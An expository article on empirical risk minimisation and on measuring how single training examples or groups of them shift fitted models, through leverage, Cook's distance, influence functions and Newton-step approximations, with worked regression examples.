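# Empirical risk minimisation and the sensitivity of fitted models to single training examples

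## Fitting a model by minimising average training loss

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a general method for fitting a model to data. It chooses the candidate model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Least-squares regression and maximum-likelihood estimation both work this way, and neural network training does so approximately.

The fitted model depends on the training examples, so a different collection may produce a different model. Statisticians have long studied how much the model changes when one or a few examples change. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) traces this question to the jackknife, a technique from 1958 that judges how uncertain an estimate is by recomputing it with observations left out. The answer is relevant to how far one bad record can distort a regression and how much a trained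 model reveals about any one person in its training data.

### Examples, loss and risk

An example is usually a pair z = (x, y) of an input and an outcome, such as a photograph of a handwritten digit and the digit itself. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gave an early statement of ERM with three components. A generator draws inputs independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, a "supervisor" attaches an outcome to each input, and a learning machine can implement some set of functions from inputs to outcomes, called the hypothesis class. In most applications, d adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, specify a function in the class. A straight line, for example, has two parameters, its slope and intercept, so d = 2.

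A loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z. Squared loss is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, absolute loss is the size of the gap, and 0–1 loss, common in classification, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk R(θ) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. ERM therefore puts the average over the n training examples in its place:

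R̂(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ, z₁) + … + ℓ(θ, zₙ)]

This is the empirical risk, and a minimiser θ̂ is any parameter setting at which it is lowest. There may be several.

For a single θ fixed in advance, the law of large numbers brings R̂(θ) close to R(θ) as n grows. But ERM selects θ̂ after seeing the data, because its training loss is low, and part of that may be luck. Vapnik reports that ERM reaches the lowest true risk in the limit exactly when empirical risk converges to true risk uniformly, that is, over the whole hypothesis class at once. On a finite sample, the minimisers of empirical and true risk generally differ. A toy plot in *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, puts them at about 1.0 and 1.1 respectively.

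Without some restriction on the class, ERM can choose a function that fits the training data but predicts poorly on new inputs. For example, a lookup table that returns the recorded outcome for every training input and zero for everything else has zero empirical risk (provided no input appears with two different outcomes), but it has learned nothing about new inputs. One remedy is to use a smaller class. Another is to add a regulariser, a penalty on complicated parameter settings, and minimise R̂(θ) + λΩ(θ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Ω is the sum of the squared parameters, neural network researchers call this weight decay. Vapnik describes a network that read digits from US postal data and made errors on 5.1% of test examples when trained by plain ERM. The same architecture made 4.1% errors when trained with a method that included a special form of weight decay.

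### A map from datasets to models

Sensitivity is easier to study if we treat the whole fitting procedure as one function that takes a dataset and returns a model. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) do this in *Stability and Generalization*. They draw on sensitivity analysis, the study of how much variation in a system's input can change its output, and treat the training set as the input. They assume that the procedure is deterministic and that the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. ERM meets both conditions as long as a fixed rule that doesn't depend on order breaks ties between minimisers.

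Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ by the removal, addition or replacement of one example. The choice matters slightly because removal leaves n − 1 examples, while replacement leaves n. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that if removing any one example changes the loss by at most β, replacing one changes it by at most 2β, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. For larger differences, *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020) measures the distance between two datasets of equal size by counting the positions at which they differ.

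Let θ̂₋ᵢ be the parameters that ERM produces when example i is left out of the training set. The leave-one-out effect of example i is the change from θ̂ to θ̂₋ᵢ, or the resulting change in a prediction or a loss.

### The mean and the median

The mean and median of a list of numbers are both solutions to simple ERM problems. The model is a single number θ, used as the prediction for every entry. The mean minimises the average squared loss, and the median minimises the average absolute loss. Moving θ slightly to the right increases its distance from each entry on its left and reduces its distance from each entry on its right by the same amount, so the total absolute loss stops falling once the two sides hold equally many entries.

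Take the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and then delete the 100.

| Loss | Minimiser, all five | Minimiser without 100 | Lowest average loss, all five | Lowest average loss without 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 22 (mean) | 2.5 | 1,522 | 1.25 |
| Absolute | 3 (median) | 2.5 | 20.2 | 1 |

The mean falls by 19.5 and the median by 0.5. Both rows use the same data, so the difference is due entirely to the loss function. If the last entry were a million instead of 100, the mean would be 200,002 and the median would still be 3.

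In the second row, with four numbers left, every point from 2 to 3 minimises the average absolute loss, including the old median, 3. The value 2.5 is only the conventional choice. Even the half-unit move therefore comes from the tie-breaking rule, and a rule that kept the old median whenever it was still a minimiser would have left the fit unchanged.

### Gradient and Hessian

Calculus explains why the 100 affects the mean so strongly. The gradient of a loss is a list of d slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If the total loss is smooth and its minimum is not on a boundary, its slopes are all zero at the minimum. The gradients of the individual examples are generally not zero there, but they sum to zero.

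For the mean, example i has loss (θ − xᵢ)² and gradient gᵢ = 2(θ − xᵢ). At θ̂ = 22 the five gradients are 42, 40, 38, 36 and −156, so the gradient from the entry 100 cancels the other four. Removing that entry leaves a total gradient of 156, so θ must decrease until the remaining four gradients sum to zero, which happens at 2.5.

How far θ must slide depends on how quickly the slope changes along the way, and the Hessian records this. Second derivatives are derivatives of derivatives, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Second Derivatives, Bilinear Maps, and Hessian Matrices* puts it, and the Hessian arranges them in a d-by-d matrix. The entry in row a and column b is the rate at which the slope for parameter a changes as parameter b moves. For the mean there is one parameter and so one entry: each example contributes 2, and the Hessian H of the summed loss is 10. (Summing the losses in place of averaging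 them multiplies everything by n and leaves the minimiser where it was.)

The larger the second derivative, the steeper the sides of the bowl and the less the fit has to move to cancel the leftover slope. With many parameters, the bowl can be steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so an example whose gradient lies along a flat direction can move the fit a long way even if the gradient is modest. For smooth problems, *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* derives roughly how far someone can move the fit by changing k of the n examples, which is about k/n times the size of a typical gradient, divided by the curvature. Rubinstein and Hopkins study formulas that combine gᵢ and H to estimate θ̂₋ᵢ without refitting.

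Absolute loss, by contrast, has a slope of +1 or −1 whatever the distance, so the 100 pulls on the median as hard as the 4 does. Its second derivative is zero except at the data points, where the loss has a kink and no second derivative exists. Estimates that divide by the curvature are therefore undefined.

### A steady minimum and an unsteady minimiser

One quantity in ERM can never move far when one example changes, provided the loss is bounded. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and M, and let S and S′ be two datasets of size n that differ by one replacement. For any fixed θ, n − 1 of the terms in the two averages are identical and the remaining term differs by at most M. The two empirical risks at θ therefore differ by at most M/n. Now evaluate the old minimiser θ̂ on the new data:

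min R̂_S′ ≤ R̂_S′(θ̂) ≤ R̂_S(θ̂) + M/n = min R̂_S + M/n

Exchanging S and S′ gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two minimum values differ by at most M/n. Removing example i also changes the minimum by at most M/n, because it changes the average at θ by (R̂(θ) − ℓ(θ, zᵢ))/(n − 1), which is at most M/n in size. The median example comes close to this limit. With data and predictions between 0 and 100, M is 100 and M/n is 20, and the lowest average loss fell by 19.2.

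For a classifier with a million training examples and 0–1 loss, replacing one example changes the lowest achievable training error by at most one millionth.

The argument places no such limit on θ̂. Suppose the hypothesis class contains only two classifiers, one that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no", and that 51 of 101 training outcomes are "yes". ERM picks the "yes" classifier, which makes 50 errors. If one "yes" outcome is changed to "no", ERM picks the "no" classifier, which also makes 50 errors, so every prediction reverses while the minimum empirical risk stays the same.

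The M/n argument does guarantee that such a jump can only be to a model that was already nearly as good. If every other model's average loss on the original data exceeds that of θ̂ by more than 2M/n, replacing one example cannot change which model is chosen. A switch therefore requires a near-tie, but near-ties are not unusual. *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization in the Presence of Multiple Risk Minimizers* (2010) considers a finite class in which exactly two hypotheses share the lowest true risk under 0–1 loss. The probability that replacing one example changes the resulting loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and no faster, so a hundred times as much data makes such a change only about ten times less likely.

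When losses are unbounded, a single extreme example can also change which model is selected, even if the best model had a clear lead over the alternatives. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) analyses this for an objective that averages only the worst fraction α of the losses. One example with loss ℓ shifts that objective by at most |ℓ|/(αn), so overturning a fixed lead takes an example whose loss grows in proportion to n. The paper constructs datasets in which one such example does overturn the lead.

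### Parameters, predictions and accuracy

"The model changed" can refer to its parameters, its predictions or its overall accuracy, and these don't always change together. If a regression includes the same temperature reading in two columns, only the sum of their coefficients affects the output, so coefficients of 3 and 0 give the same predictions as 0 and 3. The parameters can therefore differ greatly between neighbouring datasets while every prediction stays the same.

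Predictions can also change without affecting accuracy. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the population, the two constant classifiers above are each right half the time, yet they give opposite predictions for everyone. Deleting one example with a nonzero outcome from the lookup table's training data changes the table's answer at that input to zero and leaves its other answers the same. This does not noticeably change its accuracy on new data if inputs are so varied that exact repeats almost never occur.

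Accuracy changes only if some predictions change, and predictions change only if the parameters do, but the reverse does not hold. A small change in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model is insensitive to its training examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability, which limits the change in loss at every possible point, and error stability, which limits only the change in true risk. Error stability is weaker because a rise in loss at some points can offset a fall at others. An economist who wants to interpret a coefficient needs the parameters to be stable. An applicant rejected by a credit model has reason to care about one prediction, and would learn little from knowing that average accuracy was the same with or without some other customer's file.

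### Where practical training departs from ERM

Unlike least squares, training a large neural network has no exact solution that a computer can find directly, and it differs from ERM in several ways. The 0–1 loss has zero slope almost everywhere, which gives an optimiser no direction to follow, so engineers minimise a smooth substitute such as the negative log-likelihood of the correct class. They also commonly end training once performance on held-out data stops improving, when the parameters need not be at any minimum of the training loss. The M/n argument still holds in a weaker form. If each of two runs ends within ε of its own minimum, the empirical risks they reach differ by at most M/n + ε.

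A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so any minimum an optimiser finds is as low as any other. Neural network losses are not convex and have many minima, so the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the path taken. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their results for convex ERM and point out that leading methods for neural networks often rely on heuristically reducing the problem to a convex one.

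Practical training can still be treated as a map from datasets to models. *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks* (2023) defines a learning algorithm broadly enough to cover an approximate minimiser, such as the output of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a short way against the gradient. But the map must also take as input a seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs on identical data with different seeds usually end at different parameters, so anyone who compares networks trained on neighbouring datasets has to separate the effect of the example from the effect of the seed.

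## Leave-one-out refitting and its approximations

We can measure the leave-one-out effect of example i by refitting the model without it and comparing parameters, predictions or losses. The parameters change by θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂. The prediction for an input x changes by f(x; θ̂₋ᵢ) − f(x; θ̂), where f(x; θ) is the output of the model with parameters θ. The loss on an example z changes by ℓ(θ̂₋ᵢ, z) − ℓ(θ̂, z). *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines leave-one-out influence as this change in loss. A positive value means that removing example i raises the loss on z, so example i was helping the model with z.

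Deleting an example and refitting can never lower the model's loss on that example. The refitted parameters θ̂₋ᵢ do at least as well as θ̂ on the other n − 1 examples. If they also did better on example i, their total loss on all n examples would be lower than that of θ̂, which is impossible because θ̂ minimises that total. Averaging each example's loss under the model refitted without it gives leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard estimate of how the model will do on new data.

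Measuring the effect of every example by refitting takes n + 1 fits, one with all the data and one for each deletion. This is practical for a small regression but not for a model that takes weeks to train. Measuring the effect of every set of ten examples would take far more fits, since a dataset of 1,000 has about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to obtain θ̂₋ᵢ from a single fit. Linear regression has an exact formula, and other smooth problems have two standard approximations, the influence function and the Newton step.

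### An exact formula for linear regression

Removing a single training example can reverse the sign of a fitted slope. The least-squares line with an intercept fitted to the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (4,4) and (10,0) is y = 2.8 − 0.2x. The first four points lie exactly on the line y = x and the last lies far below it, so refitting without the last point gives y = x, which has slope 1.

To get the second line from the first without refitting, write each input as a vector xᵢ that starts with a 1 for the intercept, so that the last point has x₅ = (1, 10). Let X be the matrix with these vectors as its rows, y the list of outcomes, and eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ̂ the residual of example i. Take half the squared residual as the loss (the half leaves the minimiser unchanged and removes some factors of 2). The gradients sum to zero when XᵀXθ̂ = Xᵀy. Deleting example i subtracts xᵢxᵢᵀ from XᵀX and xᵢyᵢ from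 Xᵀy, so the refitted parameters satisfy

(XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ) θ̂₋ᵢ = Xᵀy − xᵢyᵢ

Now subtract (XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ)θ̂ from both sides. Most of the right-hand side cancels, which leaves

(XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ)(θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂) = −xᵢeᵢ

Only the matrix on the left remains to be inverted. Define the leverage of example i as hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. Multiplying XᵀX − xᵢxᵢᵀ by the vector (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ gives (1 − hᵢ)xᵢ, and so

θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)

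Every term on the right-hand side comes from the original fit. For the last of the five points, (XᵀX)⁻¹x₅ is (−0.28, 0.12) and the residual is −0.8, so the numerator is (0.224, −0.096). The leverage is −0.28 + 10 × 0.12 = 0.92. Dividing the numerator by 1 − 0.92 = 0.08 gives (2.8, −1.2), so deletion lowers the intercept from 2.8 to 0 and raises the slope from −0.2 to 1, as it should.

The lecture notes *The Influence of Observations* prove a version of the leave-one-out formula for any set of deleted rows, in which a matrix replaces 1 − hᵢ. They check it by deleting the first two rows of the stackloss dataset. The formula and a refit give the same change in all four coefficients to every printed digit.

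### Leverage and Cook's distance

Leverage has a concrete meaning. If yᵢ rises by one unit and the analyst refits, the prediction at xᵢ rises by hᵢ. A leverage near 0 means that the other examples determine the prediction there, and a leverage near 1 means that the line follows that one outcome almost wherever it goes. At exactly 1, the remaining data no longer determine a unique fit. With one predictor the formula is

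hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²]

where x is now the plain predictor value and x̄ its mean. The five points have leverages of 0.38, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.92. These sum to 2, the number of parameters, and in general leverages sum to d and average d/n. The outcomes do not appear in the formula at all. As CMU's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, point out, the same inputs give the same leverages whatever quantity the regression is meant to predict.

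This meaning of hᵢ also explains the division by 1 − hᵢ. If the last point rose until it lay on the line fitted to the other four, its residual would be zero and deleting it would change nothing, so the fit to all five points would be the leave-one-out line. For each unit the point rises, the fitted line at x = 10 rises by 0.92, so the gap between them closes by only 0.08. The gap starts at 0.8, so the point must rise 0.8/0.08 = 10 units to reach the leave-one-out line. Its leave-one-out residual is therefore −10, compared with an ordinary residual of −0.8. In general, the leave-one-out residual is eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

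An influential point can therefore have a small residual. Under the usual assumption of independent noise with equal variance σ², the residual at example i has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ), so residuals tend to be smallest where leverage is greatest. Among the five points, the largest residual is 2.0 and belongs to (4,4), which fits the pattern of its neighbours perfectly, so searching for the odd point by sorting residuals would start with the wrong one. The average squared residual is also misleadingly small. It is 1.6 on the training data, but about 22.9 when each point is predicted from a line fitted without it.

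A point's high leverage does not by itself change the fitted line. If the last point were (10,10), its leverage would still be 0.92, but its residual would be zero and deleting it would not move the line. A similar example from CMU starts with a cloud of points whose fitted slope is 1.96. Adding a point far from the cloud but in line with it changes the slope to 2.00, while adding a point with ordinary coordinates that does not follow the trend changes it to 1.69.

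Cook's distance, which R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, combines leverage and residual into one number. It takes the squared change in all n fitted values when example i is deleted and divides by dσ̂², where σ̂² is the estimated noise variance. Substituting the exact formula gives

Dᵢ = (eᵢ² / dσ̂²) · hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

Deleting the last point changes the five fitted values by −1.6, −0.4, 0.8, 2.0 and 9.2, whose squares sum to 92. With d = 2 and σ̂² = 8/3, its Cook's distance is 17.25. The point (4,4) has a larger residual, but its Cook's distance is only 0.23.

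The threshold for a large Cook's distance is a matter of convention. *The Influence of Observations* mentions a cut-off of 1, and also suggests comparing Dᵢ with the median of an F distribution with d and n − d degrees of freedom, which is about 0.88 here. Both rules flag only the last point. Cook's original rule, as CMU reports it, used the tenth percentile of that distribution, about 0.11 here, and would also flag (1,1) and (4,4). Those two points are influential only because the fitted line is so inaccurate. A high Cook's distance is only a reason to inspect the record.

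In real data the choice between residuals and Cook's distance changes which records come up for inspection. CMU regresses economic mobility in American communities on the share of workers with short commutes. Linton, North Dakota, and Plentywood, Montana, are among the ten largest residuals but not the ten largest Cook's distances. Kotzebue and Bethel in Alaska take their places, because unusually many people there have short commutes, which gives both towns high leverage. (Some writers use the name differently. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the unscaled parameter change θ̂ − θ̂₋ᵢ Cook's distance.)

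### The influence function

The exact formula works because the Hessian of a least-squares problem, XᵀX, is the same at every θ. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the Hessian changes with the parameters, and no such formula exists. But there is an exact formula for how fast the minimiser moves as the weight on one example changes.

Give example i weight w, leave the others at weight 1, and let θ(w) minimise the weighted total loss. Then θ(1) is the original fit and θ(0) is the leave-one-out fit. At each w in between, the weighted gradients sum to zero:

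∇ℓ(θ(w), z₁) + … + w∇ℓ(θ(w), zᵢ) + … + ∇ℓ(θ(w), zₙ) = 0

The implicit function theorem, a standard result of calculus, applies to equations of this kind. If the loss has continuous second derivatives and the Hessian H is invertible at θ̂, then for every w close to 1 the equation has exactly one solution near θ̂, and that solution varies smoothly with w. Both sides can then be differentiated with respect to w. At w = 1, the movement of θ contributes Hθ′(1) and the explicit factor w contributes gᵢ, so

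Hθ′(1) + gᵢ = 0, and hence θ′(1) = −H⁻¹gᵢ

Deletion takes w from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Assuming that θ keeps moving at its initial rate all the way gives the influence-function estimate:

θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + H⁻¹gᵢ

The chain rule gives ∇ℓ(θ̂, z)ᵀH⁻¹gᵢ for the effect on the loss at an example z. Koh and Liang (2017) include an extra factor of 1/n in both formulas in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* because they use the Hessian of the average loss instead of the sum.

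In least squares gᵢ = −xᵢeᵢ and H = XᵀX, so the influence function gives the exact formula without the division by 1 − hᵢ. For the last of the five points, it predicts that removal will raise the slope by 0.096, from −0.2 to −0.104. The true slope after removal is 1. The predicted change has the right sign but is only 8% of the true change, and an analyst who trusted it would conclude that the line still slopes downwards without the suspicious point.

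The theorem guarantees nothing about w far from 1, and in the five-point example the slope changes a lot there. The fitted slope is still −0.11 when the last point has half its weight, but it rises to 0.30 at a tenth of the weight and to 1 at zero weight. Most of the change happens between w = 0.1 and w = 0, too far from w = 1 for the tangent there to capture it.

Estimates of the change in a loss have a second source of error, because the loss is also curved. At a new point (5,5), the squared error is 10.24 when the model is fitted to all five points and 0 when the last one is left out. The influence function predicts a fall of only 1.64. With the exact parameter change, the same linear formula would give a fall of 20.48, twice the actual fall. It is safer to estimate the new parameters first and then evaluate the loss there.

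The Hessian can affect which examples seem helpful, as well as the size of their effects. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed how each training image affected the loss on one test image of a 7. When they left H⁻¹ out of the formula, every training 7 appeared to help and every training 1 to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of any two images is positive or zero. When they included H⁻¹, many training 7s turned out to be harmful.

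Forming and inverting H takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations, so Koh and Liang avoid doing either. Multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. Repeating that multiplication and correcting the result yields H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂, z) for a chosen test example z, and an inner product for each training example then gives its estimated effect. They tested the estimates on a logistic regression for all ten digits, trained on 55,000 images. For the 500 images with the largest estimated effect on one misclassified test digit, the estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. Their random version of the calculation also did well with 50,000 single-example multiplications, fewer than the number of training images.

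### The Newton step and the missing factor

A different approximation starts from the loss that remains after deletion. At θ̂, the remaining examples have total gradient −gᵢ, since all the gradients together sum to zero. Their Hessian is H − Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is the deleted example's own contribution. Replacing the remaining loss with the quadratic bowl that has this gradient and this Hessian, and moving straight to the bottom of the bowl, gives the Newton step:

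θ̂₋ᵢ ≈ θ̂ + (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ

The only difference from the influence function is that H − Hᵢ replaces H. When the loss is quadratic, as in least squares, the quadratic approximation equals the remaining loss, so the step gives the refitted model exactly. For the five points, removing the last one changes the Hessian from rows (5, 20) and (20, 130) to rows (4, 10) and (10, 30). With g₅ = (0.8, 8), the step is (−2.8, 1.2) and the new slope is exactly 1.

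The influence function underestimates the change because H includes curvature from the example being removed. In the five-point fit, the point at x = 10 supplies much of the curvature with respect to slope, since changing the slope has its largest effect that far out. In the direction H⁻¹gᵢ, the remaining examples supply only a fraction 1 − hᵢ of the original curvature, so the fit moves 1/(1 − hᵢ) times as far as the influence function predicts. For a leverage of 0.92, that factor is 12.5, which turns the predicted change of 0.096 into the true change of 1.2.

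The same factor appears outside least squares, in any model whose loss depends on the parameters only through xᵢᵀθ. In these models the gradient gᵢ is a multiple of xᵢ, and the Hessian contribution is Hᵢ = cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, where cᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to xᵢᵀθ. The Newton step therefore equals the influence-function step divided by 1 − hᵢ, where the leverage is now hᵢ = cᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. In logistic regression cᵢ = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so an example that the model classifies with high confidence has little leverage even if its input is extreme. The Newton step isn't exact here, because the curvature changes with the parameters, but it corrects the error from leaving the deleted example in the Hessian.

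The correction matters more when the leverage is higher. In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, every entry has leverage 1/5, and the influence function predicts a mean of 6.4 after the 100 is deleted, when the true value is 2.5. In a list of a million numbers, the influence function underestimates the change in the mean from deleting one entry by one part in a million.

The correction for a single example requires only its leverage, so there is little reason to omit it in linear or logistic regression. Sets of examples require more computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that influence functions use the same inverse Hessian for every query, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each set, and that practitioners rarely use the Newton step at scale for this reason.

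### From robust statistics to machine learning

Both approximations are much older than their use in machine learning. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace the precursors of these methods to an expansion that Richard von Mises published in 1947. In a 1972 Bell Laboratories memorandum, Louis Jaeckel replaced the jackknife's deletions with an infinitesimal change of weight. He called the result the infinitesimal jackknife, and it is the derivative obtained above. Frank Hampel's influence curve, from 1974, describes how an estimate responds to a tiny amount of extra probability at one point. Statisticians used it mainly to design estimators that no single observation could distort much. Hampel's version adds weight while deletion removes it, so the two conventions have opposite signs. The Newton step dates from Daryl Pregibon's 1981 work on logistic regression.

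Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve might be more of a hindrance than a help for inspecting a particular dataset. An analyst would have to construct the curve for an unknown distribution, choose one of several sample versions, and choose a way to measure its size. He thought this process obscured the problem even in ordinary linear regression. The objection is weaker for machine learning researchers, who define the estimate directly as a derivative with respect to a training example's weight and so need no unknown distribution. They must still choose whether to measure parameters, predictions or losses.

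Koh and Liang brought influence functions to a wide machine learning audience in 2017, mainly by reducing the computation enough to use them on models with many parameters. Their formulas assume that the training loss is strictly convex and that the fitted parameters minimise it. Deep networks meet neither assumption, and the estimates can be fragile for them.

### Removing groups of examples

Many practical questions concern a group, such as all the records from one hospital or all the labels from one worker. The influence function estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its members, and researchers often use this sum to search for the most damaging set of examples. But the sum can be far off even when each term is nearly right. Suppose a dataset contains 40 identical copies of one record, each with leverage 0.02. For one copy, the influence function's estimate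 is 2% too small. For all 40 together, the true change is 1/(1 − 40 × 0.02) = 5 times the estimate. The sum is too small because each term estimates the effect of deleting one copy while the other 39 remain and keep the fit close to where it was.

The influence function does worse on the same five points when an analyst removes (1,1) and (10,0) together. It predicts that deleting (10,0) raises the slope by 0.096 and deleting (1,1) lowers it by 0.096, so the predicted joint effect is zero. In fact, the slope becomes 1, because the remaining points are (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). The two estimates cancel only because each is too small by a different factor, 12.5 for (10,0) and about 1.6 for (1,1).

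In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) examined how often such failures occur on real data. They fitted regularised binary or multiclass logistic regressions to five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam emails and images of digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose groups that ought to break the approximation, such as clusters of similar inputs or examples that all had a large estimated effect on the same test case. They then retrained the model without each group.

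The estimates were usually too small, often by a wide margin, though this pattern didn't hold for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. They still put the groups in nearly the right order. Rank correlations between estimated and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. The Newton step was much closer to the actual effects on the datasets where the researchers computed it, though it had visible errors on the hospital data. Most of the influence function's error therefore came from using the old Hessian, as in the five-point example, and relatively little came from curvature changing along the way.

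The good rankings are harder to explain. Koh and colleagues prove that when a group consists of k copies of one example, the influence function underestimates the Newton step by a factor of 1/(1 − khᵢ). For general groups, they construct counterexamples on synthetic data. In some, the influence function and the Newton step have opposite signs. In others, which involve only copies of single points, the signs agree but the factor varies so much between groups that the rankings become unreliable. Their theory guarantees limited error under strong regularisation, but the regularisation in their experiments was too weak for this to explain the results. They conclude that real datasets have some helpful property that nobody has identified. An analyst can reasonably use influence functions to decide which groups to examine first, but should refit before quoting the size of an effect.

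A compromise is the rescaled influence function, which Rubinstein and Hopkins attribute to several recent papers. It adds up the single-example Newton steps instead of the single-example influence functions. For the pair (1,1) and (10,0), it predicts a slope of about 0.85. The true value is 1, and the influence-function estimate is −0.2. The method corrects for each example's leverage but not for how removing one example changes the effect of removing another, so it would still fail in the case of the 40 copies.

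### Proving that the Newton step is accurate

Experiments like these show that the Newton step is often accurate but give no guarantee for the next dataset. Earlier guarantees depend on global strong convexity, the condition that the loss on the remaining examples has curvature of at least some m > 0 in every direction and at every possible θ. Let G be the length of the largest single-example gradient at θ̂, and let L limit how fast the Hessian changes as θ moves. After the removal of k examples, the distance between the Newton step and the refitted parameters is then at most

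L k² G² / (2m³)

The proof follows the gradient along the step. If the Hessian were constant, the gradient would be zero at the end of the step. Because the Hessian can change, a gradient of up to L/2 times the squared length of the step can remain. The step is at most kG/m long, so squaring its length puts m² in the denominator. Converting the remaining gradient into a distance to the minimum adds the third factor of m.

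The cube makes the bound very sensitive to weak curvature, and in logistic regression m can be zero. Each example contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which decays exponentially as the parameters grow and the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. A regulariser adds some curvature everywhere, but usually not much. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that, with the amount of regularisation that gives the best predictions, the older bound grows roughly as k²n/d², so more data would make it worse. With one example removed, 100 parameters and a million training examples, the formula bounds the error at about 100, ignoring constants, although the whole parameter vector has a length of around 1.

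A loose bound makes some methods for deleting a person's data from a trained model add more noise than they need. These methods estimate the refitted parameters, then add random noise to hide the error of the estimate. The amount of noise has to match the proven bound on that error, even if the true error is thousands of times smaller.

Rubinstein and Hopkins replace the global assumption with three conditions that involve only the Newton step and the region around it. The first requires the remaining loss to have curvature of at least m within some radius r of the end of the step. The second limits how much the Hessian changes between θ̂ and that point, counting only the effect of the change on the direction of the step. This bounds the gradient left at the end of the step by some c, and the third condition is c/m < r. By their theorem, the remaining loss then has a minimum within c/m of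 the end of the step. If the loss is convex, this minimum is the refitted model.

At the end of the Newton step, the remaining gradient has size at most c. Moving a distance s from there in any direction raises the slope in that direction by at least ms, as long as s is below r. Beyond the distance c/m, the loss is therefore rising outwards in every direction, so the lowest point within radius r must lie within c/m of the end of the Newton step. A larger r makes the third condition easier to meet but extends the region over which the first must hold. An analyst can locate this region after computing the Newton step, which is an advantage over earlier work. Some earlier results also limited the assumption to a smaller region, but that region had to contain the refitted parameters, whose location was still to be estimated.

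### Error rates in logistic regression

Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the theorem to logistic regression without regularisation, on inputs whose d features are independent standard Gaussians, assuming that both k and d are much smaller than √n. The errors then have the following sizes, omitting constants and factors logarithmic in n. These rates are tight, meaning that the true errors have the same order of magnitude.

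| Distance between | Average over random sets of k | Worst set of k |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and refitted model | kd / n² | (k² + kd) / n² |
| Influence function and Newton step | (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n² | (k² + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n² |

When the second row is much larger than the first, it is essentially the influence function's error, because the Newton step then nearly matches the refitted model. For k = 1 and d = 100, the Newton step's error on an average example is about 100/n², and the influence function's is about 1,010/n². For the worst single example, the errors are about 101/n² and 1,001/n². The rates differ by a factor of about ten in both cases, and by about √d in general when k = 1.

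The gap between the two rates narrows when more examples are removed. With the same 100 parameters, the ratio of the rates is about 2.5 for 25 random examples and 1.8 for the worst 25. Once the worst set contains many more examples than the model has parameters, both rates are close to k²/n² and neither method has the better rate. For random sets, however, the ratio grows again when k exceeds d, because removing a random fraction of the data weakens the curvature by about the same fraction in every direction, and the influence function does not account for this.

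The rescaled influence function matches the Newton step's rate for the worst sets but has a worse rate for large random ones. Rubinstein and Hopkins show that multiplying it by n/(n − k) corrects for the lost curvature and matches the Newton step's rate for large random sets too, with almost no extra computation.

Either approximation is accurate enough for most purposes here, even though the influence function's error is ten times the Newton step's. One example's gradient has length of about √d and the Hessian grows in proportion to n, so deleting the example moves the parameters by about √d/n. The influence function's relative error is about d/n, which is the average leverage, as the factor 1/(1 − h) would suggest. With d = 100 and n = 100,000, this error is about 0.1%, compared with about 0.01% for the Newton step. The choice matters when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction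 of the number of examples, or when some examples have much more leverage than average.

Rubinstein and Hopkins present the Gaussian setting as a deliberately simple test case for their general theorem. When n is large compared with d², Gaussian inputs all have roughly similar leverages, so the setting has no counterpart to the point (10,0). In least squares, the influence function is wrong by a factor of about 12.5 for a point with leverage 0.92, however many other points there are. The rates describe the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show how much of an error would fall on a particular coefficient or prediction. Without convexity, the theorem establishes that a minimum exists near the Newton step but not that retraining would find it.

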